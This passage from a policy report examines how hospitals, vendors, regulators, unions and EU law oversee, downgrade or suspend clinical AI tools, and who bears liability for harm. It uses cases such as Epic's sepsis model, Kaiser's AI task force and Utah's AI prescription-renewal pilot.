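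| Hospital committee | Reports from every unit that uses the tool | Pause, restrict or withdraw it throughout the hospital |
| Vendor | How the software works and what each update changes | Correct the product or withdraw it from every customer |
| Regulator | Test results and reports of harm that reach it | Restrict or remove a product everywhere, if the law covers it |

Frontline staff and committees need each other's information. Finlayson and colleagues' *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care from laboratory tests and vital signs. Its accuracy dropped suddenly when the data management software changed, because the new software recorded the same measurements slightly differently. No nurse could have seen this difference at the bedside, but a committee that monitored the model's inputs might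 have. A nurse is more likely than a committee to notice first when a ward begins to admit an unusual kind of patient.

Finlayson and colleagues therefore want committees to track each model's accuracy and clinicians to flag anything odd. They also want committees to make reporting easy and to tell whoever reported a problem what happened next. Staff who never hear back may well stop reporting.

Vendors know their products best, but they also have a commercial reason to keep them in use. Epic's sepsis model was running in hundreds of American hospitals when the evaluation showing its poor performance was published. *Lifecycle answerability for artificial intelligence-enabled medical device software* observes that the publication did not by itself oblige Epic or any hospital to respond by a particular date. Epic later replaced the model. A test at several centres found that the new version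 was better at telling which patients had sepsis, but its performance varied markedly between institutions, so each hospital would still need to check its own results.

Regulators can act for every hospital at once, but only on the products they cover. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device, including some decision-support tools. It does not regulate many tools for administration and documentation, some of which are not subject to any federal regulation.

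The FDA often has little evidence on how patients fare, even with the products it covers. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched trial registers and medical journals for every AI device the agency had cleared by December 2025. Only 34 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had been evaluated on outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. The search could have missed some studies, but far too few to explain the gap. A hospital therefore can't assume that a regulator will tell it when to stop using a device.

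### Planning the stop before the launch

That leaves most of the work to hospitals. *AI Safety in Health Systems* (Joyce, Economou and Silcox, 2026) sets out how they could organise it. The paper, from Duke University and its health system, draws on a workshop and interviews with hospitals, AI developers and regulators.

They recommend that each tool have two owners, one who knows the clinical work it affects and one who knows the technology. A separate team should oversee the owners, if possible with no members in common. This makes sense because an owner has often championed the tool and may be slow to admit that it has failed. A governance body above both decides who has the final say on safety.

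Before launch, the owners should set limits for errors and falling accuracy, and plan what to do if the tool crosses them. The plan should cover how to pause the tool and also how staff will work without it, which is easy to neglect. A hospital can switch off a sepsis alert and go back to its old checks, but if its dosimetrists have become slow at planning radiation by hand, switching off the planning software could delay treatment.

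The governance body should also keep a searchable list of every clinical AI tool in use and who is responsible for each.

Duke Health has added an AI flag to the system its staff already use to report safety problems. When someone flags an event, the tool's owners join the usual investigation, along with a clinical reviewer and a monitor from the AI governance team. Serious events go to the leaders of AI governance. Nurses don't have to learn a second reporting system, but a reporter may not know that AI was involved, and patients are even less likely to know.

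Joyce and two colleagues, all of whom work at Duke, describe Duke's system but do not show that it has made patients safer. Their advice is sensible mostly because it would have a hospital decide in advance what it would otherwise have to argue about in an emergency.

In 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, published guidance with the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies. According to Joyce and colleagues, the guidance counts near misses and deteriorating performance as patient safety events. A hospital that followed this definition would investigate a failing model before it had harmed anyone. Under a narrower definition, Michigan's nurses might have had to wait until a patient was injured.

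### What happens after launch

Hospitals seem to put more effort into approving AI than into monitoring it afterwards. Bryan Health, one of the examples in the Duke paper, has five groups that can each assess a proposed tool with 12 questions, covering clinical, technical, legal, quality and data issues. It was still working out its criteria for monitoring tools in use.

According to Yesil (2026), in *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, a 2026 review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found that nearly all of the projects had involved doctors in development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the system after launch.

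Yesil's conclusion that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live" is too strong, because researchers may not report a mechanism that exists, especially if they were writing about how they built the model. Twelve studies would also be a small sample, and the finding is hard to check because his post doesn't name the review or its authors.

*Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for cases where nobody has clearly taken on the job of monitoring and correcting a clinical AI system. The term does not mean that no law applies. A hospital may be legally responsible for a tool's errors and still have no employee whose job is to look for them.

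### Kaiser Permanente's task force

Some nurses' contracts give unions a role before a tool is introduced. Kaiser Permanente's 2025 agreement with the Alliance of Health Care Unions, which represents about 62,000 of Kaiser's more than 240,000 employees, involves staff throughout a tool's life. It sets up a task force of five union and five management members to discuss any technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. It also encourages more than 3,500 existing teams of frontline workers and managers to suggest problems that AI might solve.

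The task force can recommend how Kaiser should develop and introduce AI, but the agreement gives it no explicit power to veto a purchase or suspend a tool.

Researchers from MIT Sloan sat in on the negotiations and describe two disputes that weakened the final wording. The unions wanted a role from the "inception" of each project, when someone first defines the problem. Managers doubted this was practical, and one warned it would lead to grievances over whether Kaiser had consulted workers early enough. The agreement says Kaiser will consider employees' input over a technology's life, which "may include" identifying the problem.

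The word "override" was also contentious. Managers argued that licensed clinicians are already legally responsible for their decisions, so their licences were protection enough. But the unions also represent people without licences, who may have good practical reasons to disagree with AI. The final text omits the word and says that AI should support the judgment of clinicians and other staff, and that people should be able to evaluate it and intervene "as appropriate". It does not specify who decides what is appropriate.

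The researchers conclude that these commitments are not clear, enforceable guardrails. One of the researchers, Thomas Kochan, advised both sides on AI before the talks and admires the agreement overall, which makes the criticism somewhat more credible.

The unions also asked for a list of the AI tools that Kaiser uses. Managers replied that compiling one might not be feasible, which the researchers think is partly because Kaiser spreads its technology decisions widely. The lack of a list could limit the task force as much as its lack of a veto, because members can't ask Kaiser to suspend a tool they don't know about.

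The task force may still be influential if the executives who choose Kaiser's technology sit on it. The agreement states an intention to include senior leaders with experience in technology, but does not guarantee that they will be the ones who buy it. It is too early to judge the results, because the unions reached their contracts only in March 2026, after two strikes, and Kaiser then had 120 days from ratification to set up the task force.

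### What European law will require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires a stop button or similar control, which is mainly the developer's responsibility. It must bring the system to a halt "in a safe state". A sepsis alert could simply go silent, but abruptly stopping software that adjusts a drug infusion could be dangerous, so the developer has to work out what the pump should do once the software stops.

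Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the organisation has reason to think that the system poses a risk even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and inform the supplier and the authorities without undue delay.

If these rules had applied to Michigan, the hospital would have needed overseers with real authority, and the nurses' reports might have obliged it to act. But the Act does not say how many false alerts amount to a risk, or who in a hospital decides, so a hospital would still need a committee like Michigan's. The list in Article 26 resembles the four conditions for meaningful oversight that van de Sande and his co-authors proposed, except that it does not mention time. A hospital could argue that it had given a nurse the authority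 and training to oversee a system, even if it had left her no time to do so.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed high-risk uses, such as emergency triage and exam marking, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law. Until then, whether a European hospital has a plan to suspend its AI depends on other laws and on the hospital itself.

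### Stopping part of a system

A hospital doesn't have to choose between leaving a system fully on and switching it off. Liu and Liu (2026), in *From Decision Support to Delegated Clinical Action*, propose five levels of autonomy, and a hospital could move a task down a level when something goes wrong. A sepsis tool could work at any of them:

| Level | Liu and Liu's name for it | What a sepsis tool might do |
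|---|---|---|
| A0 | Informational support | Show the patient's recent vital signs together |
| A1 | Advisory decision support | Warn of sepsis and suggest a blood test |
| A2 | Human-confirmed execution | Prepare the order for the test, which a clinician must approve |
| A3 | Bounded delegated action | Order the test itself, within set limits |
| A4 | Adaptive autonomous management | Manage tests and treatment over time as the patient's condition changes |

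The levels apply to a particular task in a particular workflow, so one product can be at A1 for fluids and A3 for blood tests. The largest change in authority comes between A2, where a clinician must give explicit, informed approval for each patient before anything happens, and A3, where the system acts without that approval. The Utah chatbot that renews prescriptions would probably count as A3, as would an alert that automatically summons a rapid response team.

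*A Futures Framework for Clinical AI Governance* notes that existing frameworks do not clearly define how human oversight should change as systems become more autonomous. Liu and Liu try to fill that gap with two documents. The first states what the system may do and under which conditions, much as Nevada's law states what a nurse may do. The second gives the evidence that the system is safe enough to have that authority in a particular hospital and lists the remaining risks.

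If the conditions no longer hold, the hospital would withhold, downgrade or suspend the action. For a tool that orders blood tests at A3, withholding could mean that it does not order a test for a patient whose record lacks key data. Downgrading could move the tool to A2 for all patients, so that a clinician has to approve each test. Suspending could mean that the tool stops ordering tests but continues to display vital signs.

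Under such a scheme, COVID-19 could have triggered a downgrade at Michigan before nurses complained, because the patients no longer resembled those on whom Epic had developed the model. The hospital would have needed to write that condition down in advance, and few people in 2019 would have thought to include a pandemic. A more general condition, such as a sudden jump in the number of alerts, would have worked better.

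The scheme is a proposal, and Liu and Liu say independent researchers still need to test whether people agree on the levels, how much work the scheme creates and whether it improves care. The levels can also understate a system's power. The alert at St. Rose would probably be A1, although in practice it worked much like an order. A doctor who approves every prepared order without reading it has turned A2 into something close to A3. Liu and Liu partly allow for this by recording how strongly a system influences decisions, but this rating does not determine the system's level.

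*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* argues that human review is most meaningful before an action that is irreversible or has serious consequences, and less meaningful as a nominal final check. This suggests that a hospital should be more cautious about moving drug orders to A3 than blood tests.

Higher levels also make problems harder to notice. Michigan's nurses complained because every false alert interrupted them. If the software had ordered the tests and drugs itself, fewer people would have had a reason to question each decision, and the committee might have learned of the problem much later. A hospital that moves a task to A3 therefore needs to replace the warnings its staff used to give, for example by having clinicians do a weekly review of a random sample of the system's actions.

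## Should professionals keep the final say, and who answers for harm?

Software that orders a drug without a clinician's approval takes the final say away from the clinician and makes it less clear who should answer for any harm to the patient. Doctors and legal scholars disagree on both points. Someone other than the decision-maker can be liable for the harm, but doctors and scholars often treat the two issues as one question.

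### The case for the clinician

Andrew Parsons of the University of Virginia and Adam Rodman of Harvard accept that AI can already match or beat doctors at some kinds of diagnosis. They argue in an October 2026 commentary that treatment is different. Their argument, as summarised in UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026), runs roughly as follows:

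1. Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, so there is often no single correct answer.
2. Many patients differ from the people in trials, so good doctors sometimes depart from the textbook answer.
3. Someone must answer for that departure.
4. Only someone with a stake in the outcome can do so, and AI has nothing to lose.

They conclude that clinicians must own treatment decisions however accurate AI becomes. They add that clinicians own a decision only if they still reason about it, so a doctor who approves AI's plans without reading them would not own those decisions.

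The first step supports the patient's authority better than the doctor's, because the patient lives with the result. Doctors learn what patients want by asking, and software can ask too. The fourth step is also open to doubt. A company has a stake if the law makes it pay for mistakes, and a doctor's stake can lead her to practise defensively, for example by ordering a scan mainly to avoid a lawsuit.

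The argument is most convincing for patients like the woman on dialysis in Nevada, for whom the usual treatment was dangerous and someone had to take responsibility for departing from it. It is much weaker for a stable patient who needs a repeat prescription for blood pressure tablets.

### The case against relying on her

Nicholson Price, a law professor at the University of Michigan, thinks oversight of medical AI depends too much on individual clinicians. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* gives his reasons. Most clinicians lack the time or expertise to evaluate an AI system, and automation bias makes them worse at it. They also can't see some faults by looking at a single case. One algorithm for detecting pneumonia on X-rays worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of the first hospital's surroundings.

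In the short term, Price wants hospitals to give clinicians narrow, well-defined oversight tasks and proper support. In the long term, he wants regulators to test whether AI is safe with little clinician oversight, and he wants experts to audit random samples of its work. This approach could also bring care to places with few specialists.

In *Clinician in the loop*, an article in The BMJ, Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) object that the present arrangement shifts responsibility for AI's safety from developers to doctors. They describe an endocrinologist who judges a thyroid nodule to be a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probably cancer. If she accepts the warning, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document and justify her decision and may be liable if the AI was right.

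Price's critics can reply that the institutions he would rely on are not ready. Almost none of the AI devices in Lunde's review had been evaluated on patient outcomes, and Price himself notes that many small hospitals lack the staff to test AI. An audit would also come too late to help a patient whose catheter only the nurse has noticed. If hospitals dropped the bedside check before regulators had built a replacement, patients would be left without either safeguard.

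Clinicians can be a worthwhile safeguard even if they are an imperfect one. In Chanda's trial, doctors usually kept a correct answer when the AI contradicted it. Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right in their BMJ article that nobody should treat the clinician as a failsafe, but that is a reason to add safeguards such as audits, which catch different errors, rather than to remove the clinician.

### Does a human check cost lives?

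One argument against giving doctors the final say is that it would make decisions less accurate. In several trials, AI alone did better than doctors who used it. If this holds in practice, doctors who can overrule AI will change right answers to wrong ones more often than they correct its mistakes, and some patients will die as a result.

Suppose an AI system makes 10,000 treatment decisions and gets 200 (2%) wrong. A doctor reviews them all. She corrects 80 of the mistakes but also overrules 196 (2%) of the 9,800 correct decisions. The number of wrong decisions rises from 200 to 316.

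Her review would look even worse with a better AI. If the AI made only 50 mistakes and she still overruled 2% of its correct decisions, she would add 199 errors and could remove at most 50. She might also catch a smaller share of the AI's mistakes. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that people monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails.

The argument assumes each decision has a right answer. A blood thinner can lower an elderly patient's risk of stroke while raising her risk of serious bleeding, and the better choice depends partly on which she fears more. An AI system that always picks the option with the longest average survival could score perfectly on a test and still give her a treatment she would have refused.

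It also treats all errors as equally harmful. In the example, the doctor's review would be worthwhile if the 80 mistakes she corrected were, on average, more than about two and a half times as harmful as the 196 she introduced. That is possible, because a doctor is more likely to notice a tenfold overdose than a slightly inferior choice of tablet.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If an AI system makes a fatal error once in 10,000 cases, a test on 500 cases has about a 5% chance of revealing it.

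Finally, AI's errors are likely to be correlated, because many clinics may use the same model. Patients could still be better off on average if there were fewer mistakes in total. But a shared mistake may be harder to notice when the second opinion comes from the same model. Once someone finds it, a single update can correct it everywhere. This supports the audits Price wants more than it supports having every doctor check every case.

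The argument from accuracy is therefore strongest for narrow decisions with answers that experts can check, in places where someone has tested the AI on real patients. For those decisions, saying that professionals should keep the final say "however accurate AI becomes" seems too strong. But most of the trials in which AI did best used written cases, so they don't yet show that removing the doctor would save lives.

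### Blame for following AI and for rejecting it

A doctor who follows bad advice from an AI can be sued, and the patient can argue that the doctor should have noticed the mistake. She can also be sued for rejecting good advice, since the patient can point to the warning on the screen. In both cases, the court has to decide whether a reasonably careful doctor might have done the same.

Price and two other legal scholars suggested in 2019 that American law might discourage doctors from following unusual AI advice, because courts favour standard care. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested this on about 2,000 American adults. Each read about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI system recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or five times as much, and her doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. In every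 version, the treatment harmed her. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024. They added German physicians because German courts rely heavily on medical experts whom they appoint themselves, while American courts usually leave the decision to a jury. These are the average ratings, with higher numbers meaning less blame:

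| Who judged | Standard dose, AI agreed | Standard dose, AI disagreed | High dose, AI agreed | High dose, AI disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American adults, 2020 | 5.77 | 4.55 | 5.09 | 3.87 |
| American adults, 2023 | 5.45 | 5.03 | 5.16 | 4.74 |
| German adults | 5.24 | 4.94 | 4.80 | 4.73 |
| German physicians | 6.03 | 5.79 | 6.07 | 5.31 |

(The paper prints 60.07 where the table has 6.07, an obvious misprint on a seven-point scale.)

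In a study where the patient was always harmed, American adults blamed the doctor less if the AI had recommended the dose she gave, whichever dose it was. They were more forgiving of a doctor who followed bad advice than of one who rejected good advice. Fear of a lawsuit should therefore push doctors towards following AI, especially when it recommends standard care.

Tacconelli and colleagues say they replicated the earlier result, but the effect was much smaller. The AI's agreement made a difference of 1.22 points among Americans in 2020 and 0.42 points in 2023. Attitudes to AI may have changed, or the participants may have differed, since the later analysis left out nearly half of the Americans for failing attention checks or not finishing. Among Germans, the differences were in the same direction, but some could be due to chance.

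A rating of reasonableness is also not a verdict. All but one of the averages are above the midpoint of the scale. The participants heard no expert witnesses and did not discuss the case with other jurors.

### Mock jurors and the missed brain bleed

Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University asked more than 1,300 people to act as mock jurors. In one of their two cases, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. When no AI was involved, just over 56% of the jurors sided with the patient, according to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). That fell to 50% when an AI system had also missed the bleed, and rose to nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

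Jurors were more lenient when they were told about the AI's mistakes. When the AI had also missed the bleed, half of jurors sided with the patient, compared with a third of those told how often the AI's all-clear results were wrong.

In a newer study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the team tested whether the way radiologists work with AI also affects blame. In the study, 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had correctly flagged. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it first without AI and again with it.

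| How the radiologist read the scan | Jurors who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Once, after seeing the AI's result | 106 of 142 (75%) |
| Twice, before and after seeing it | 74 of 140 (53%) |

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the radiologist was wrong and the patient suffered the same injury in both versions, so the experiment cannot show whether reading twice is safer for patients. A hospital that adopted double reading to reduce its legal risk could use more of its radiologists' time without catching any more bleeds.

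Neither study tested a radiologist who followed a false alarm. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, said in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that radiologists have incentives not to disagree with AI, and that patients then face anxiety and extra tests. Those patients are unlikely to sue over a scan that finds nothing, so the courts may do little to change those incentives.

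Radiologists disagree about who should be responsible when AI contributes to harm. In a European survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% expected the radiologist to take legal responsibility, and another 41% favoured sharing it with the manufacturer.

### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* to describe how a person with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the nearest human similarly protects the system and the company that built it.

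A doctor who has to approve 200 AI-drafted orders in an hour would be in this position. She has 18 seconds for each order, but her signature makes her look responsible for all of them. The endocrinologist with the thyroid scan is a less clear case, because she can examine the patient and override the AI but can't find out how it reached its conclusion.

A doctor who had the time, information and authority to stop an AI error, such as an obvious overdose, but let it through is not in a crumple zone and deserves some of the blame. As a rough test, the fewer of the four conditions for effective oversight a hospital meets, the less fair it is to blame the clinician.

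A fairer system would match liability to control. The developer would answer for faults in the model, the hospital for how it set up and staffed the system, and the clinician for problems she could reasonably have noticed.

### When US rules rely on the clinician's review

American law gives developers a reason to keep a clinician involved. Under a 2016 law, the 21st Century Cures Act, decision-support software does not count as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

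- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as CT scans or heart tracings.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

A tool that suggests a drug and shows the test results and guideline behind the suggestion might qualify, so its maker wouldn't need FDA review before selling it. Software that reads CT scans can't qualify, even if it shows the basis for its findings, and neither can software that advises patients directly.

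The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions in January 2026. Its earlier guidance treated a single specific recommendation as a sign that software was a device. The agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that offers only one recommendation, provided only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. In the trial of sepsis treatment advice, doctors did at least as well with one recommendation as with several options, so the trial gives little reason to object to this change.

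A bigger weakness is that the fourth condition does not require anyone to show that clinicians find the software's errors. It concerns only what the software is meant to let them do. Explanations have not reliably helped clinicians find errors, and a nurse with six patients may have no time to read one. The BMJ article's complaint applies here, because a developer can avoid a safety review partly on the grounds that a doctor will check the software's work.

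Still, some exemption makes sense. Doctors have long used textbooks and reference tables that no regulator approved, and the FDA could not review every digital version of them.

### Utah's prescription pilot

The exemption cannot cover AI that acts without a professional reviewing its recommendation. Utah, which can temporarily waive its own rules for companies testing AI, is testing this kind of AI with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot renews prescriptions. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), patients confirm their identity online and answer health questions, and the chatbot checks a national pharmacy database for a valid prescription. It then renews the prescription or passes the patient to one of the company's doctors.

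The AI can renew about 190 common drugs for chronic conditions, for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances such as opioids. A physician's part shrinks over three phases, which state officials describe in Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026):

| Phase | Who sends the renewal to the pharmacy | When a physician reviews it |
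|---|---|---|
| 1 | A physician, on the AI's recommendation | Before it is sent, in every case |
| 2 | The AI | Soon afterwards |
| 3 | The AI | Afterwards, in a random sample of cases |

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser version of phase 2, in which the company checks only 10% of renewals. Reviewing every case could catch a dangerous renewal before the patient had taken many tablets, but a 10% sample would miss most dangerous renewals.

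The state originally let the pilot advance after 250 renewals in total. It now requires 250 within each group of drugs, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, and the office must approve the advance. This is an improvement, but 250 is still a small number. Even if none of the 250 contained a serious error, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as 1.2%.

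### The first results

Doctronic says its AI matches clinicians' decisions 99.2% of the time, Fortune (2026) reports. The company's earlier evidence came from urgent-care telehealth cases, in which the AI's treatment plan agreed with the clinician's 99% of the time but its diagnosis agreed in only four cases out of five, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). Handling an urgent-care case is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a drug for another 90 days.

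The pilot's own figures are lower. Fierce Healthcare reports that in the first five months the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the company's physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case. At least one physician approved renewal in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it.

For every 1,000 requests, that means the AI would recommend 720 renewals. The first physician would question about 65 of them, and about 22 would get neither physician's approval. The AI would decline to renew the other 280 by itself, and physicians thought this was too cautious in 31% of such cases, or about 87.

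The 97% figure is biased upward because a second physician reviewed only the renewals that the first had questioned. She might also have objected to some that the first approved.

The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical licensing board, reports that physicians agree with the AI as often as they agree with one another. But the physicians judged each prescription renewal using the information the AI had gathered. If a patient had developed kidney disease since her last prescription and did not mention it, the AI and the physician could both approve a drug that was no longer safe for her.

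Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledges this problem in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The pharmacy database shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her recent test results or diagnoses. The office says missing information matters most in the long-term treatment of chronic disease, which is what the pilot covers.

Even so, it recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their medical records or have a free telehealth appointment, but not refuse those who decline. It pointed out that about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and that most states already let pharmacists give some refills without a prescriber's approval. It also cited an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they do not take their medicines as prescribed.

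These are fair reasons not to demand perfect information. But the pharmacist's refill is for emergencies, and in Utah it covers 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. The estimate of deaths also includes people who skip their medicine because of cost or side effects, and faster renewals would not help most of them.

The memo also shows that the original list of drugs was less cautious than it sounded. The memo says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet proposes requiring recent blood tests for several of the listed drugs, including two blood thinners. The office also wanted Doctronic to drop flecainide, a heart rhythm drug that is no longer on the company's list.

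About three months after the launch, nobody had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated disagreements between its AI and physicians as minor-to-moderate risks at worst. But a physician was still approving every renewal, so these results are weak evidence of how safe the AI would be alone. The office did not yet have strong evidence of benefits.

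To find out whether the pilot helps, Utah would need to compare missed doses, hospital visits and serious side effects between patients who can use AI renewals and similar patients who can't, because the AI's agreement with physicians doesn't measure those outcomes.

### The medical board asks for a halt

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the state had made it. On 20 April, 11 of its 14 members asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. Alan Smith, the board's chair, told the Associated Press that the message to the board had been, "Yes this is going on. And no, you don't have a say in it."

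Officials refused because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They also noted that the board's role is advisory, while the AI office can change or cancel the pilot. The board helps regulate Utah's doctors, but it had no power to stop software from doing part of a doctor's job. The protest did have an effect, since the state has since set up a joint working group with the board and removed some risky drugs from the pilot.

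The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 internal medicine doctors and medical students, objected in June to letting AI approve prescription renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It argued that a refill request sometimes gives a doctor the chance to discover that a patient is getting worse. It also said that agreement between AI and physicians does not prove that the AI is safe on its own, and asked for independent evidence first.

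Doctors have an interest in keeping prescribing to themselves, but the request for independent evidence is still sound. The concern about missed chances is harder to assess. It depends on doctors using refill requests to check on patients, but according to the state's memo, many practices process them in queues with limited review. If so, the AI's questions about side effects may be more thorough than the review some patients get now.

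### Who pays if a renewal causes harm?

Every prescription in Utah's pilots carries a physician's name and licence, even when the AI sends it without the physician seeing it. The companies must insure themselves against harm caused by AI, and patients can still sue. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told IT Brief UK that "we will take the risk".

However, the company's terms of service had stated that Doctronic "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and had limited claims to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office called for the company to remove the malpractice waiver and to exempt renewals in the pilot from the limit. The office now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

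Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace (*Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, 2026) that courts have not worked out whether to hold the company responsible in the way they would a doctor, mostly because nobody has asked them to.

Federal law is another uncertainty, because Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Doctronic's executives would not tell the Associated Press whether they had sought the FDA's permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), but later FDA leadership could take a different view.

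Utah has also moved on to first prescriptions. *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026) describes a pilot in which an app from Nolla Health can prescribe creams and other topical treatments for mild acne. A physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the app prescribes by itself and a physician reviews its decisions daily. After that, physicians check a weekly sample. Acne is a sensible place to start, because a poor choice of cream rarely does lasting harm and the app can choose only from treatments approved in advance.

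By Parsons and Rodman's standard, no clinician in these pilots owns a decision that the AI makes alone, because none reasons about it beforehand. The physician whose name is on the prescription could end up in a moral crumple zone, blamed for harm she had little control over. She has some control, since physicians set the rules the AI follows and she can decline the job. The company's insurance may cover a patient's claim, but her licence is also at stake, and Utah has not said how it would judge a physician over a harmful renewal she never saw.
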